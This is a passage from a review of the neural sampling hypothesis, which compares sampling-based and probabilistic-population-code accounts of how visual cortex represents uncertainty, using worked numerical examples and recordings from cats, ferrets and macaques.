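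*Bio-inspired Learning and Decision-Making with Probabilistic In-Memory Computing Hardware* (Dalgaty, Kawasaki and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of rule to a network that computes prediction errors, the differences between its input and what its current state implies. In a neuron, *x* could be the membrane voltage. The error 1 − *x* would arrive through synapses, the pull −*x* would resemble the leak that returns a cell to its resting voltage, and the noise would come from irregular background input. The paper also applies the rule, more slowly, to synaptic strengths, which gives a Bayesian neural network, a model that averages over many possible settings of its weights.

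A cortex that samples in this way must match its noise to its drift. Without noise, *x* settles at 0.5, which is the right best guess, but nothing indicates how uncertain it is. If the noise has twice the matched standard deviation, the variance of *x* is 2 instead of 0.5, and a later stage that used the fluctuations to estimate uncertainty would greatly underestimate the strength of the evidence.

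### Gibbs sampling and spikes

Gibbs sampling updates one variable at a time. It holds the others at their current values, computes the probability of each possible value of the chosen variable given the others, and draws a new value from that distribution.

Suppose two cells each represent a feature that is present (on) or absent (off). A cell's log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "on" divided by the probability of "off", is −1 if the other cell is off and +1 if it is on. The cell should therefore turn on with probability 27% if the other is off and 73% if it is on. If the two cells take turns redrawing their states, a procedure called Gibbs sampling, they end up agreeing 73% of the time. Textbook model neurons already do this arithmetic: they start from a bias (−1), add a synaptic weight (+2) if the other cell is active, and fire with a probability that rises with the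 total. Hoyer and Hyvärinen thought the brain would need something like Gibbs sampling, because no neuron has access to the activity of the whole population.

Real spikes do not fit the scheme exactly. A Gibbs sampler can switch a variable on and then off at successive updates. A spike lasts about a millisecond, but its effects on the cell that fired and on its targets last much longer, and nothing cuts them short. Gibbs sampling is also reversible, meaning that its sequence of states has the same statistics forwards and backwards. A spiking network is not reversible, because the after-effects of a spike always follow the spike.

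In *Neural Dynamics as Sampling*, Buesing, Bill and colleagues (2011) modelled a network of spiking neurons as a non-reversible sampler. Each spike switches its cell's variable on for a fixed time, during which the cell cannot fire again. The membrane potential equals the log-odds that the variable should be on, given the other cells. When the cell can fire, its rate is those odds divided by the fixed time.

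For the mouse, a "cat" cell would need to be on 25% of the time, which is odds of one to three. If each spike counts as "on" for 20 milliseconds, the cell should then stay off for 60 milliseconds on average before spiking again. That averages one spike every 80 milliseconds, or about 12.5 per second. The firing rate is proportional to the probability, so another neuron could read the probability by counting spikes.

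Buesing and colleagues proved that, after an initial settling period, the states of such a network follow the intended distribution. If the cells that represent the evidence are held on or off, the rest sample from the posterior. The proof covers distributions in which cells influence one another in pairs, with equal strength in both directions. Pecevski, Buesing and Maass (2011) extended the approach to more complicated dependencies in *Probabilistic Inference in General Graphical Models through Sampling in Stochastic Networks*. These include "explaining away", in which evidence for one cause makes another less likely. For example, a rustle is weaker evidence of a cat when the wind can also be heard.

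Real neurons can fire again soon after a spike, but less readily. When Buesing and colleagues included this in their model, they could prove only that each cell behaves correctly while its input is steady, although the errors in their simulations were very small. In *Sampling on Discrete Spaces with Temporal Point Processes*, Stewart and Sahani (2026) instead let each variable be the number of spikes a cell has fired in a sliding window, and proved that their network samples the right distribution even with gradual recovery after a spike. The network still needs symmetric connections and a memory that weights every spike in the window equally, and they acknowledge that it is not obvious that biological circuits have either.

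To demonstrate the sampler, Buesing and colleagues simulated binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image and perception alternates between them. Their network had 217 cells with different preferred orientations. Cells excited others with similar preferences and inhibited those with very different ones. With no input, the network drifted through patterns that each represented one clear orientation. When they switched on two cells for one orientation and two for the perpendicular one, the network spent nearly all its time at one of the two orientations and switched abruptly between them. The distribution of times between switches resembled the human data. They kept the model simple and did not intend it as a realistic account of rivalry.

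### A network trained to sample

In 2020 theorists took the opposite approach and started from the anatomy. They modeled a small patch of visual cortex with separate excitatory and inhibitory cells and a fixed amount of noise, then trained its connections without specifying a sampling algorithm. For each training image, the activity of 50 excitatory cells had to match the means, variances and correlations of the exact posterior under a statistical model of natural images. The training also rewarded fast fluctuations. The network had only 15 adjustable parameters to match more than 6,000 target numbers.

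The noise entering the network was the same for every image, so the connections had to shape it, suppressing the fluctuations when contrast was high and the posterior narrow. After the researchers trained the network on one image patch at five contrasts, it produced nearly correct distributions for 500 new patches. Its main error was that negative correlations were too weak.

The trained network also developed two well-known features of cortex that it was not trained to produce. It oscillated at gamma frequencies (20 to 80 cycles per second), and its activity overshot when a stimulus appeared. Control networks with the same architecture, trained to match only the means, or the means and variances without the correlations, showed neither. This is good evidence that fast sampling in circuits of this kind produces cortex-like activity. It is weaker evidence that the cortex oscillates because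 it samples, since other functions could produce the same activity.

### Five samples in a fifth of a second

The most obvious objection to sampling is that it is slow. Animals often react within a few hundred milliseconds, and neural activity at one moment resembles activity a moment earlier, so successive samples partly repeat one another. If this correlation decays exponentially with a correlation time of 20 milliseconds, the effective number of independent samples is the duration of the activity divided by twice the correlation time. In 200 milliseconds, a circuit would therefore get 200/40 = 5 effective samples.

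In the bell-curve example the posterior variance is 0.5, so the error of the mean estimated from *n* samples is √(0.5/*n*). The last column of the table applies the same sample counts to the mouse.

| Length of activity | Effective samples | Error of the estimated mean | Chance that a 25% "cat" never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | 1 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 200 ms | 5 | 0.32 | 24% |
| 2 s | 50 | 0.10 | under 0.001% |

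Five samples give a fairly good best guess. Even a perfect reasoner would be uncertain about the true value of *x* by 0.71, and adding a sampling error of 0.32 increases the total error by only about 10%. Some theorists argue that one sample is often enough for a decision. But sampling was supposed to convey uncertainty, and five samples do that much less well. An estimate of the variance from five independent draws is typically off by about 70%, and the mouse would miss the cat almost one time in four.

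A posterior with several peaks is even harder to sample. In perceptual rivalry, each percept lasts for seconds, so a 200-millisecond stretch will usually contain only one, however quickly the cells fluctuate around it.

One possible solution is to run many samplers in parallel. Legenstein and Maass (2014), in *Ensembles of Spiking Neurons with Noise Support Optimal Probabilistic Inference*, found that a single neuron per variable cannot keep up with rapidly changing probabilities, but a group of neurons per variable can. Dalgaty and colleagues propose estimating uncertainty instantly from the spread across many parallel chains. Ten copies of the sampler in the example would collect 50 samples in 200 milliseconds and cut the error to 0.10. However, the copies have to fluctuate independently. If the averages of any two copies had a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of copies could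 not reduce the error below 0.10. Such correlations are a concern in the cortex, because changes in brain state affect many cells together.

Another reply is to use a better algorithm. Langevin dynamics takes a random walk, so it often undoes its last move. A sampler with momentum keeps going in the same direction for a while, overshoots, and swings back. Aitchison and Lengyel (2016), in *The Hamiltonian Brain*, argued that cortical oscillations and onset transients are signs of an efficient sampler with momentum, built from excitatory and inhibitory cells. The trained network of 2020 fits this idea, since it produced a fresh sample every few tens of milliseconds, about ten times as fast as Langevin dynamics, and its activity was not reversible in time because inhibition tended to follow excitation.

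The overshoot helps for a related reason. A later stage that averages the last 100 milliseconds of activity will at first include samples from before the stimulus appeared, and the overshoot compensates for them. Soo and Lengyel (2022) sped up sampling further by adding auxiliary neurons (*Auxiliary neurons in optimized recurrent neural circuit speed up sampling-based probabilistic inference*).

Stewart and Sahani found that spikes can give a sampler a form of momentum. In their sampler, each spike counts for a window of fixed length and then expires. They compared it with a sampler that has the same target distribution but drops each spike at a random time, so it often reverses a change soon after making it. Across 63 target distributions, fixed expiry gave 1.4 to 2.0 times as many effective samples for the same number of events. It also outperformed three versions of a stronger rival method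 when the variables influenced one another weakly, but did worse than them when the coupling was strong, which is where inference is hardest.

These gains are small compared with what is needed. Going from five samples to 50 takes a tenfold improvement, and the trained network is only about as fast as the 20-millisecond example already assumes. Only parallel copies could plausibly provide the rest of the improvement. *Stochastic Computations in Cortical Microcircuit Models* is more optimistic, concluding from simulations that sampling in realistic cortical circuits may be fast enough for approximate answers to everyday problems.

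### Probabilistic population codes: adding spikes to multiply likelihoods

In 2006, Wei Ji Ma and colleagues proposed the main rival theory, the probabilistic population code. In this scheme, the activity of a whole population of neurons encodes a distribution at once, so the circuit does not have to wait for samples to accumulate. The theory relies on a convenient property of Poisson-like spike counts.

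Suppose a "left" cell fires 4 spikes on average for an object on the left and 2 for an object on the right, and a "right" cell does the reverse. If the counts are Poisson, the likelihood ratio for left against right is 2 raised to the power of the left count minus the right count. If two such visual cells fire 3 and 1 spikes, they favour the left by 2² = 4 to 1. If two touch cells with the same preferences fire 2 and 1, they favour the left by 2 to 1. Independent pieces of evidence multiply, so the combined ratio should be 8 to 1. A further pair of cells that adds the visual and touch counts gets 5 and 2, which gives the same ratio, 2³ = 8.

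The same method works for a continuous quantity such as direction. If every cell's average response is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and the cells cover all directions evenly, then a population that fires *N* spikes encodes a posterior with a standard deviation of 10/√*N* degrees. Four spikes give 5 degrees and 100 spikes give 1 degree, so more activity means more certainty.

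Trial-to-trial variability plays a different role here. The counts on each trial define a complete distribution, which varies slightly between trials. This variability is one source of uncertainty, and its statistics determine which operation combines evidence correctly. Addition works for Poisson-like noise, but independent Gaussian noise of fixed size would require a nonlinear combination. The theory explains how a brain could cope well with its existing noise, but gives no reason to add more.

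Population codes can combine evidence about one quantity by adding spike counts, but they need a further nonlinear computation to average over variables such as lighting or viewpoint, which a sampler can just ignore. Buesing and colleagues add that learning has proved difficult to implement in population-code models, and that such deterministic schemes are hard, though not impossible, to reconcile with spontaneous firing and with percepts that switch between interpretations.

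### Two descriptions of one population

The two theories may not exclude each other. Shivkumar, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples*, considered a standard model in which each V1 cell samples the intensity of one small image feature. They then asked what the cells' activity implies about a different quantity, the orientation *s* of a pattern that an experimenter has put on a screen. After many samples, with *r* standing for the cells' average rates, the answer is

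P(*s* | *r*) ∝ *g*(*s*) × exp[*h*₁(*s*)*r*₁ + *h*₂(*s*)*r*₂ + …]

This is the formula for a probabilistic population code. Each weight *h*ᵢ(*s*) measures how strongly the pattern at orientation *s* overlaps with the feature that cell *i* represents, relative to the noise in the image. The formula has this form because the averaged samples reconstruct the image, and an orientation is more probable the closer its pattern is to that reconstruction.

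So the same cells can be both samples of local features and parameters of a distribution over orientation. In this model, uncertainty about orientation depends only on the average of the samples, not on their variance. Adding noise to a picture can therefore make orientation harder to judge without making the neurons more variable. An experiment that found no increase in variability would not refute sampling, unless the experimenter knew which variables the cells represent.

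The derivation assumes a very large number of samples. With few samples, the distribution over orientation is too wide and changes from run to run. The weights also depend on the images, so a later brain area would have to learn new weights for gratings, plaids or rotated photographs of houses. Shivkumar and colleagues chose the model for its simplicity and do not claim that it describes V1 especially well.

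### What each theory predicts

| | Neural sampling hypothesis | Probabilistic population code |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Follows uncertainty about the features that the cells represent, so it falls when a stimulus appears or its surroundings make it less ambiguous | Stays roughly proportional to the mean count; greater uncertainty appears as fewer spikes |
| Correlations between cells | Mirror the posterior, so they change with the image and with expectations | Arise from noise in the circuit; the code can accommodate them but does not derive them from uncertainty |
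| Activity without a stimulus | Consists of samples from the prior | No specific prediction |

*Neural variability and sampling-based probabilistic representations in the visual cortex* describes the central disagreement between sampling theories, in which the variability of neural responses represents perceptual uncertainty, and rival theories, in which the average response represents it.

The prediction about correlations comes from competition between explanations. If either of two features could account for an edge in the image, samples that contain one will tend to lack the other, so the cells representing them will be negatively correlated for that image. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-based Bayesian inference in recurrent circuits of stochastic spiking neurons*, predict that the prior expectations stored in a circuit's connections also create correlations, which look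 just like the effect of a small change in the stimulus.

The prediction about spontaneous activity follows from the rules of probability. If an animal's model of the world is accurate, the average of its posterior over everything it sees must equal its prior. In the mouse example, a suspicious shape appears on 24% of visits to the corner, and on those visits the probability of a cat is 0.25. On the other 76%, the probability is about 0.053. The weighted average is 0.10, which is the prior for a cat. So if activity in the dark consists of samples from the prior, it should resemble the mixture of activity that natural scenes evoke.

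Experimenters have tested several of these predictions in visual cortex. Even if all of them were confirmed, we would still not know whether the cells need randomness. *Where's the noise?* describes a self-organising recurrent network that has no noise, yet its responses vary from trial to trial, vary less once a stimulus appears, and resemble its spontaneous activity. An experimenter who could not see the network's internal state would mistake the variation for noise.

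### Could a deterministic circuit do the same job?

Sampling helps because it takes uncertainty into account, and randomness is only a way of doing that. Suppose the mouse loses 1 unit of food by running away, and the equivalent of 100 units by staying when there is a cat. The expected loss from staying is 0.25 × 100 = 25, so the mouse should run, even though a shadow is more likely. A circuit that stored 0.25 as a steady firing rate would make the right choice every time. If a circuit drew five samples instead, none of them would be "cat" 24% of the time, and the mouse would stay.

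The best noise-free system also outperforms sampling in the bell-curve example. Without noise, the Langevin rule settles at the correct mean, and the variance depends only on the reliability of the prior and the observation, which a circuit could store. Dalgaty and colleagues report that small prediction-error networks reach a solution in about 15 steps without noise, while a similar model with Langevin noise needs more than 200.

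Sampling looks better as the number of variables grows. For one variable, five evenly chosen values represent a distribution better than five random ones. For 100 variables, a grid with five values of each has about 10⁷⁰ points, but the error of random sampling depends only on the number of independent draws. Deterministic methods that need less computation than a grid usually assume a simple shape for the posterior, such as a single peak or independent variables. In rivalry between two perpendicular gratings, a single-peak approximation might settle on one grating and ignore the other, or on an orientation halfway between them that neither eye sees.

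A circuit that samples does not need physically random fluctuations. Computers run Monte Carlo methods on pseudorandom numbers, which a deterministic formula generates. Since the voltage noise from ion channels is too weak for most sampling models, a cortical sampler would probably get most of its variability from the irregular but possibly deterministic activity of other neurons. If the cortex does sample, this variability is useful because it makes the circuit visit states in proportion to their probability. Noise from any other source would work if it had the same effect, but noise that only made the cells less reliable would distort the answer.

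## What cortical recordings say for and against sampling

The neural sampling hypothesis concerns the whole distribution of a population's activity, so experimenters can test it against variances, correlations and activity without a visual stimulus, all of which they once averaged away. Recordings, mainly from the visual cortex of ferrets, cats and monkeys, have matched several of its predictions. In most cases, though, another account predicts the same recordings, so the most informative results are those for which the accounts make different predictions.

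### Predictions from photographs

The broadest set of tests is in *Neural variability and sampling-based probabilistic representations in the visual cortex*. Its model starts from a recipe for a small patch of an image:

image = contrast × (feature 1 × strength 1 + feature 2 × strength 2 + …) + noise

In the model, each feature is a striped patch with its own position and orientation, and each V1 cell represents the strength of one feature. A cell's membrane voltage is a sample from the posterior over that strength, with a new independent sample about every 20 milliseconds. The voltage determines the firing rate. The statistics of natural photographs fixed nearly all the model's parameters. The researchers tuned only three to neural recordings and did not refit them for each new result.

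If a cell's activity samples from the posterior over a feature's strength, it should fluctuate most when the screen is blank and less as contrast rises. Suppose the feature's strength has a prior variance of 1, the image noise also has a variance of 1, and the contrast is known. The image then adds a precision equal to the contrast squared, so the posterior variance is 1/(1 + contrast²). On a blank screen the contrast is 0, so the variance stays at 1 and the cell samples from the prior. The variance falls to 0.5 at a contrast of 1 and to 0.1 at a contrast of 3.

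### Activity without a stimulus

If the cortex samples, its spontaneous activity should resemble its average response to natural scenes more than its average response to artificial patterns. Pietro Berkes and colleagues tested this in 2011 with electrodes in the V1 of awake adult ferrets. They compared spontaneous firing patterns with those evoked by natural films, drifting gratings (moving stripes) and random blocks. The patterns evoked by natural films matched the spontaneous ones most closely.

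The match depended on which electrodes detected spikes together, as well as on how often each one did. Suppose two electrodes each detect spikes in 20% of time bins, and do so together in 15%. Shuffling each electrode's record separately in time leaves both at 20% but cuts the coincidences to about 4%. Spontaneous records shuffled this way resembled film-evoked activity less closely. Shuffling also weakened the match in the model, but by less, possibly because the model leaves out the way activity across a real cortical population rises and falls together.

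This match could also arise without sampling. A network's connections limit the patterns it can produce, so it will tend to produce similar ones with and without input. Even the noise-free network in *Where's the noise?* shows the resemblance. The match is closer with natural films than with gratings, so the explanation must depend on the type of input. But a cortex's connections could adapt to natural scenes without the cortex drawing samples.

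### Variability falls when a stimulus appears

The model also predicts that variability should fall when a high-contrast image replaces a blank screen, an effect called variability quenching. Recordings from anaesthetised cats and monkeys show this effect, as does a new analysis of existing recordings from awake macaques. In cats, the membrane voltage varied less at high contrast than at low contrast, whether or not the stimulus had the cell's preferred orientation. Rotating a grating changes a cell's average response a great deal but does not make the grating harder to see, so the model predicts that the Fano factor should stay about constant, as it did in awake macaques.

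High contrast also raises the mean spike count, which can change the Fano factor by itself. With mean matching, which compares only sets of responses with the same distribution of mean counts, the Fano factor still fell as contrast rose. This counts against the simplest probabilistic population code, in which the variance is a fixed multiple of the mean. In simulations, a decoder that accounted for the changes in variability often identified the stimulus much better than one that ignored them, so later brain areas could in principle use these changes.

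The variance in V1 falls less than twofold when a stimulus appears, which is awkward for the sampling account because a viewer's uncertainty about what is on the screen falls far more. The researchers reply that nonlinear steps in later areas can turn this modest reduction into a very large change in confidence.

Circuit models can produce quenching without reference to uncertainty. In some, a network with weak input forms patterns of activity that wander across the cortex, and a strong stimulus holds the pattern in place. In others, activity fluctuates around a single state, and a stronger stimulus increases inhibition, which damps the fluctuations. Either mechanism would explain why the Fano factor falls when a stimulus appears. Both can be compatible with sampling, since a circuit that samples must have some way to adjust its fluctuations, but quenching alone cannot show that the circuit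 uses those fluctuations to represent anything.

### Stimulus size and cortical layer

Stimulus size separates the accounts better. A larger image gives more information about the scene's contrast, so Festa and colleagues predicted lower variability for larger images, and found it on average. But cortical layers have different connections, and Nurminen, Bijanzadeh and colleagues examined them separately in *Size tuning of neural response variability in laminar circuits* (2026). They passed electrode arrays straight down through the V1 of two anaesthetised macaques and showed gratings from 0.1 to 26 degrees across. They analysed 82 multi-units, each of which may combine spikes from several neighbouring neurons. A cell's receptive field is the part of the visual scene that drives it directly. The table gives the median change in the Fano factor.

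| Layers | Grating the size of the receptive field, compared with a blank screen | Twice that size, compared with the receptive-field size | 26 degrees, compared with the receptive-field size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper (31 units) | −34% | No clear change | +17% |
| Middle (15 units) | −24% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Deep (36 units) | −14% | Fell | No clear change |

After mean matching, doubling the size of the grating lowered variability slightly in the middle layers too, and the largest grating lowered it in both the middle and deep layers. The upper layers still did not fit the prediction. Units differed within every layer, so the medians reflect the proportions of different kinds of unit.

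More surprisingly, very small gratings raised the Fano factor above its blank-screen level in 55 of the 82 units. The simplest sampling model predicts a slight fall, because even a small patch should reduce uncertainty on average. The rise is hard to attribute to units being almost silent, and so hardly able to vary, on a blank screen, because larger gratings reduced variability in the same units. Small eye movements could have carried a tiny grating in and out of the receptive field even though the animals were paralysed, and Nurminen and colleagues could exclude this for only some electrode placements.

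No model fits every layer. A wandering-pattern model predicted the rise in variability for large stimuli in the upper layers, but not the results in the other two. Models in which inhibition damps the fluctuations seem to fit the middle and deep layers but not the upper ones. Festa and colleagues also considered a version of their sampling model in which a stimulus's surroundings add to a cell's response instead of multiplying it, and this version predicts higher variability for larger images. The upper-layer results therefore refute one sampling model but not sampling in general. But if the theory can accommodate both a rise and a fall, stimulus size tests it only when the theorist says beforehand which version applies to which cells.

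### Fluctuations of gain

Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, argue that the Fano factor is the wrong measure of uncertainty. In their model, a neuron's expected spike count on each trial is its usual response *f* multiplied by a random gain, which averages 1 and has a standard deviation of σ. The spikes then occur at random around that expected count, so

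variance = *f* + σ²*f*²  and  Fano factor = 1 + σ²*f*

Suppose a clear stimulus evokes 20 spikes with σ = 0.2, and an ambiguous one evokes 5 spikes with σ = 0.4. The gain is twice as variable for the ambiguous stimulus, but the Fano factor is 1.8 for both because the lower spike count offsets this difference.

Hénaff and colleagues tested this in macaque V1 and in V2, the next visual area. They showed mixtures of drifting gratings and made the orientation harder to judge by lowering the contrast or widening the range of orientations. In one neuron, cutting the contrast from 100% to 33% halved the response and raised σ from 0.10 to 0.25. Across the population, stimulus uncertainty had an average correlation of 0.40 with gain variability and −0.06 with the Fano factor. However, they estimated the uncertainty from each neuron's own responses, not from an animal's judgements.

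V2 cells, unlike V1 cells, respond selectively to visual textures such as water or flowers. Random-noise images without a distinctive texture evoked more gain variability than textured images in V2 but not in V1. So in each area, gain variability followed uncertainty about the features that area represents.

This result supports the idea that variability carries information about uncertainty, but it fits poorly with fast sampling because the gain changes too slowly for a single neuron to provide a series of fresh samples during one glance. Hénaff and colleagues propose that later areas read uncertainty from how much the gain differs across neurons at one moment, and in their simulations a decoder could do this from a brief response.

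They also offer a mechanism that does not require a posterior. In divisive normalization, a widely observed form of gain control, a neuron's input is divided by the summed activity of its neighbours. If a constant amount of noise enters that sum, then

σ = (noise × exponent) / (constant + neighbours' activity)

With a noise level of 1 and an exponent of 2, σ is 0.2 when the denominator is 10 and 0.1 when it is 20. A high-contrast stimulus excites the neighbouring neurons more, which raises the denominator, so the gain varies less. Hénaff and colleagues fitted the model to high-contrast data, and it also matched the low-contrast data.

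Normalization and inference are hard to separate because the image recipe above already links them. To infer a feature's strength, a cell has to divide its input by an estimate of the contrast, and its neighbours' activity provides one. Noisy normalization could be how the cortex carries out the inference, or it could be ordinary gain control with some noise. An experiment could distinguish these two possibilities by changing uncertainty while holding the neighbours' activity constant. The texture result doesn't fully meet this condition, since textures probably drive a V2 cell's neighbours harder than noise images do.

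### Variability shared between neurons

The sampling model makes more detailed predictions about correlations between neurons than about variances. It predicts that pairs of cells that respond to similar stimuli also fluctuate together, both with and without a stimulus. Recordings from awake macaques show this in both conditions, and the average correlation during a stimulus was close to zero (0.011), as in the model. Shared wiring would also produce this pattern, because cells with similar inputs tend to have similar preferences.

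Farzmahdi and colleagues derived a less obvious prediction. Neighbouring features in a photograph often belong to the same surface, so a single factor, such as local contrast, scales them all, whereas distant features often belong to different objects with separate factors. They tested both descriptions on 10,000 photographs and found that a shared factor fitted better when two cells' receptive fields overlapped, while separate factors mostly fitted better when the fields did not overlap.

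A larger image reveals more about the factors that apply, which lowers the correlation between overlapping cells and raises it between distant ones. Suppose two overlapping cells each have a variance of 10, with 4 from uncertainty about their shared factor, 1 from image noise that affects both cells, and 5 private to each. Their correlation is 5/10 = 0.5. If a larger image halves the uncertainty about the shared factor, the shared variance falls to 3 and the total to 8, so the correlation drops to 0.38. Two distant cells might share a variance of only 1 and each have a private variance of 9, most of it from their separate factors. If the larger image halves the private variance, their correlation rises from 0.10 to 0.18.

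Farzmahdi and colleagues tested this in nine recording sessions from four anaesthetised macaques, using natural images 1 degree and about 6.7 degrees across. For pairs whose receptive fields both lay at the centre of the image, the average correlation fell from 0.109 to 0.089 with the larger image. For pairs with one cell at the centre and one outside the small image, it rose from 0.047 to 0.052. The change switched from a fall to a rise at a separation of about 1 degree. These changes are small, but had the predicted direction in every session and remained after mean matching. Correlations in the simulations were much larger, falling from 0.96 to 0.78 in one example, so the model predicts the direction of the change far better than its size.

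A general change in brain state would not easily explain this result, because it would tend to move all the correlations in the same direction. Noisy normalization can describe it, as Farzmahdi and colleagues acknowledge. Stronger normalization lowers the correlation between two cells that share a normalization signal and raises it between cells with separate signals. But the normalization model does not predict which pairs share a signal, whereas the sampling model predicted this from photographs before anyone looked at the neurons, so this result is probably the best evidence for the sampling theory so far.

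### Learning a task makes neurons more redundant

The sampling account also predicts that sensory neurons will carry more overlapping information once an animal has learned a task. If these neurons represent posteriors, they must combine evidence from the eyes with expectations fed back from higher areas, and after learning, the same expectation reaches many cells. On the traditional view, learning and attention instead make a population more efficient by removing correlated noise, the variability that neurons share.

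Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, tested the two views in V4, a mid-level visual area. They trained two macaques on two separate tasks, telling horizontal from vertical patterns and telling the two diagonals apart, and recorded from V4 over the weeks of training. They measured redundancy using linear Fisher information. Suppose two cells each respond with 2 more spikes to one pattern than to the other, and each has a variance of 4. Each cell carries 2²/4 = 1 unit of information, so two independent cells would carry 2 units. If their noise has a correlation of 0.5, together they carry only 2/1.5 = 1.33 units. The redundancy is the difference, 0.67.

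Redundancy was near zero at the start of both tasks and rose in both monkeys as they improved, until about half of the information in an average neuron was also present in others. Redundancy did not rise consistently when the monkeys passively viewed the patterns on the same days, so a permanent change in the wiring from the eyes is an unlikely cause. Redundancy also grew within a trial as evidence accumulated, which the theory predicts because an early impression should shape the response to later frames.

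Individual neurons became more informative, as did the recorded population in three of the four cases, so the increase did not come from a loss of information. This fits the idea that the neurons were receiving information from unrecorded cells. Liu and colleagues note that connections within the visual cortex, rather than feedback from higher areas, could spread the information, and that redundancy might serve a different purpose, such as making the signal easier to read.

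The experiment is stronger evidence that sensory neurons take part in inference than that they do so by sampling. The simulations used a sampling model, but any scheme that sends a fluctuating belief back to many sensory neurons would create redundancy, even if each neuron encoded that belief as a steady firing rate.

### Variability over the course of a glance

A still picture evokes a burst of V1 activity that settles over a few hundred milliseconds, while the Fano factor gradually declines. Biswas and Coen-Cagli (2026), in *A probabilistic model of visual segmentation explains early visual cortical dynamics*, attribute these changes to the process of dividing a scene into objects. Their model alternates between estimating which segment of the image each location belongs to and re-estimating what each segment looks like. Its neurons represent the features at each location, and their variability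 reflects the remaining uncertainty.

Part of that uncertainty concerns which segment the location belongs to. Suppose a cell fires at an average rate of 10 if its location belongs to a dog and 4 if it belongs to the grass. If the two are equally probable, uncertainty about the segment contributes a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 × (10 − 4)² = 9. Once the model gives the dog a probability of 90%, the contribution falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 36, or about 3.2. Variability therefore declines as the segments become clear, even though the picture has not changed.

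In simulations with 12 natural images, the model produced the initial burst and the declines in firing rate and Fano factor without any parameters fitted to neural data. A test with 100 other images gave similar results. The model also produced stronger responses near the borders of objects, which other researchers have found in awake macaques.

This is weaker evidence than a new recording would be. Biswas and Coen-Cagli compared the curves with published responses of anaesthetised macaques to drifting gratings, but their simulations used natural images. They also left out the first four rounds of the computation, in which the random starting point dominated. The results depended on which layer of an image-recognition network supplied the features. A layer of another network did not reproduce the burst, even though it predicted V1 responses about equally well. Circuit models also produce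 declining variability after a stimulus appears.

The model makes one prediction that would be hard to get from gain control. If a hint changed how a monkey divided up an unchanged picture, the variability of its V1 neurons should change too. In some simulations, the same image led to different segmentations from different starting points, and the Fano factor fell in one case and rose in the other.

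### Brain state and movement

Much trial-to-trial variability probably has nothing to do with the image. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues tried to predict the spikes of 154 neurons in anaesthetised cats, first from the film the cats were shown, then from the film plus electrical signals from the surrounding cortex, which reflect its general state. Adding these signals improved the predictions, most of all for the most variable neurons. For one reliable neuron, the share of the response that the model explained hardly changed, from 48.9% to 49.1%. For a highly variable neuron recorded at the same time, it rose from 5.2% to 8.1%, which still left most of that neuron's activity unexplained.

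Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues cite rodent studies that link variability across the whole brain to running, pupil size and whisker movements. An experimenter who did not measure these would record the effects of movement as random differences between trials. This is a particular concern when comparing spontaneous and evoked activity in awake animals, which can move during both.

Brain state and movement account for much of the variability, but they don't readily explain how it depends on the image. If an experimenter shows large and small images in random order, both get the same mixture of drowsy and alert moments, so state changes would not be expected to lower the correlations of one group of pairs while raising those of another. State changes could still exaggerate or hide an effect of uncertainty, especially under anaesthesia, which produces large, slow fluctuations in cortical activity.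 The recordings of layers and of pairs both came from anaesthetised monkeys.

### Priors that do not behave as Bayes' theorem requires

All these tests assume that the brain combines priors with evidence roughly as Bayes' theorem prescribes. Under that rule, a prior should matter more when the evidence is weaker. If the evidence favours "the object moved" by 4 to 1, a prior of 0.8 gives a posterior of 94% and a prior of 0.2 gives 50%, a gap of 44 percentage points. If the evidence favours movement by only 1.5 to 1, the posteriors are 86% and 27%, a gap of 58 points.

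Subramanian, Pearson and Sommer (2026), in *Selective encoding of priors for flexible categorization but not Bayesian inference*, measured this gap in two macaques. The animals made a quick eye movement and then reported whether an object had shifted during it. A coloured cue told them whether the chance of a shift was 0.2 or 0.8. The researchers made the evidence worse either by requiring the eye movement, which briefly degrades vision, or by blurring the object.

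The monkeys relied more on the prior when they had to move their eyes, as Bayes' theorem requires. They relied on it less when the object was blurred, even though the theorem also requires more reliance on the prior in that case. Subramanian and colleagues explain the effect of blur with a learned boundary between "moved" and "did not move" that shifts with the prior but does not depend on how reliable the image is.

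They also recorded from 79 neurons in the frontal eye field, a brain region that helps control eye movements. After the object landed, 46 of the neurons responded differently under the two priors. This difference shrank as the blur increased, as did the monkeys' use of the prior (the correlations across sessions were about 0.4). The difference did not change significantly with the demand for an eye movement. The neurons' responses therefore matched the behaviour that violated Bayes' theorem rather than the behaviour that obeyed it.

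Subramanian and colleagues' result shows that an animal can use priors without the inference that sampling is supposed to carry out, so an effect of expectation on neural activity is not enough to establish that the neurons represent a posterior. The result does not refute sampling in V1, because they measured firing rates, not variability, in a region far from the early visual cortex, and the Bayesian part of the behaviour may depend on other areas.

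### An experiment to tell the codes apart

Kuo and Walker (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Optimizing Experimental Design to Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes*, argue that existing experiments have failed, largely because of their design, to settle what early visual neurons encode. These neurons may encode only the likelihood, as in the standard probabilistic population code, with later areas incorporating the prior, or they may encode the posterior, as in sampling. The two hypotheses make different predictions only if the prior changes, so an experiment needs two contexts with different priors and some stimuli that appear in both.

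The main quantity in their framework is the information gap. An experimenter trains one decoder to read a likelihood from the neural activity and then combine it with the known prior, and another to read the posterior directly. The gap is the expected difference in their performance, which equals the average of

D = Σ P × log₂(P/Q)

over trials. Here P is the true posterior, Q is the best estimate available to the mismatched decoder, and the sum covers all the possible stimuli.

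Suppose stripes tilt left on 80% of trials in context A and on 20% in context B, and a cue tells the animal which context applies. If the stripes are too faint to favour either tilt, the correct probability of "left" is 0.8 in context A and 0.2 in context B. If V1 encodes only the likelihood, it responds the same way in both contexts, and a posterior decoder can do no better than answer 0.5. Its loss is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. If the stripes are clear enough to favour "left" by 99 to 1, the prior hardly matters and the average loss is about 0.01 bits. Faint stimuli are therefore much more useful for telling a likelihood code from a posterior code.

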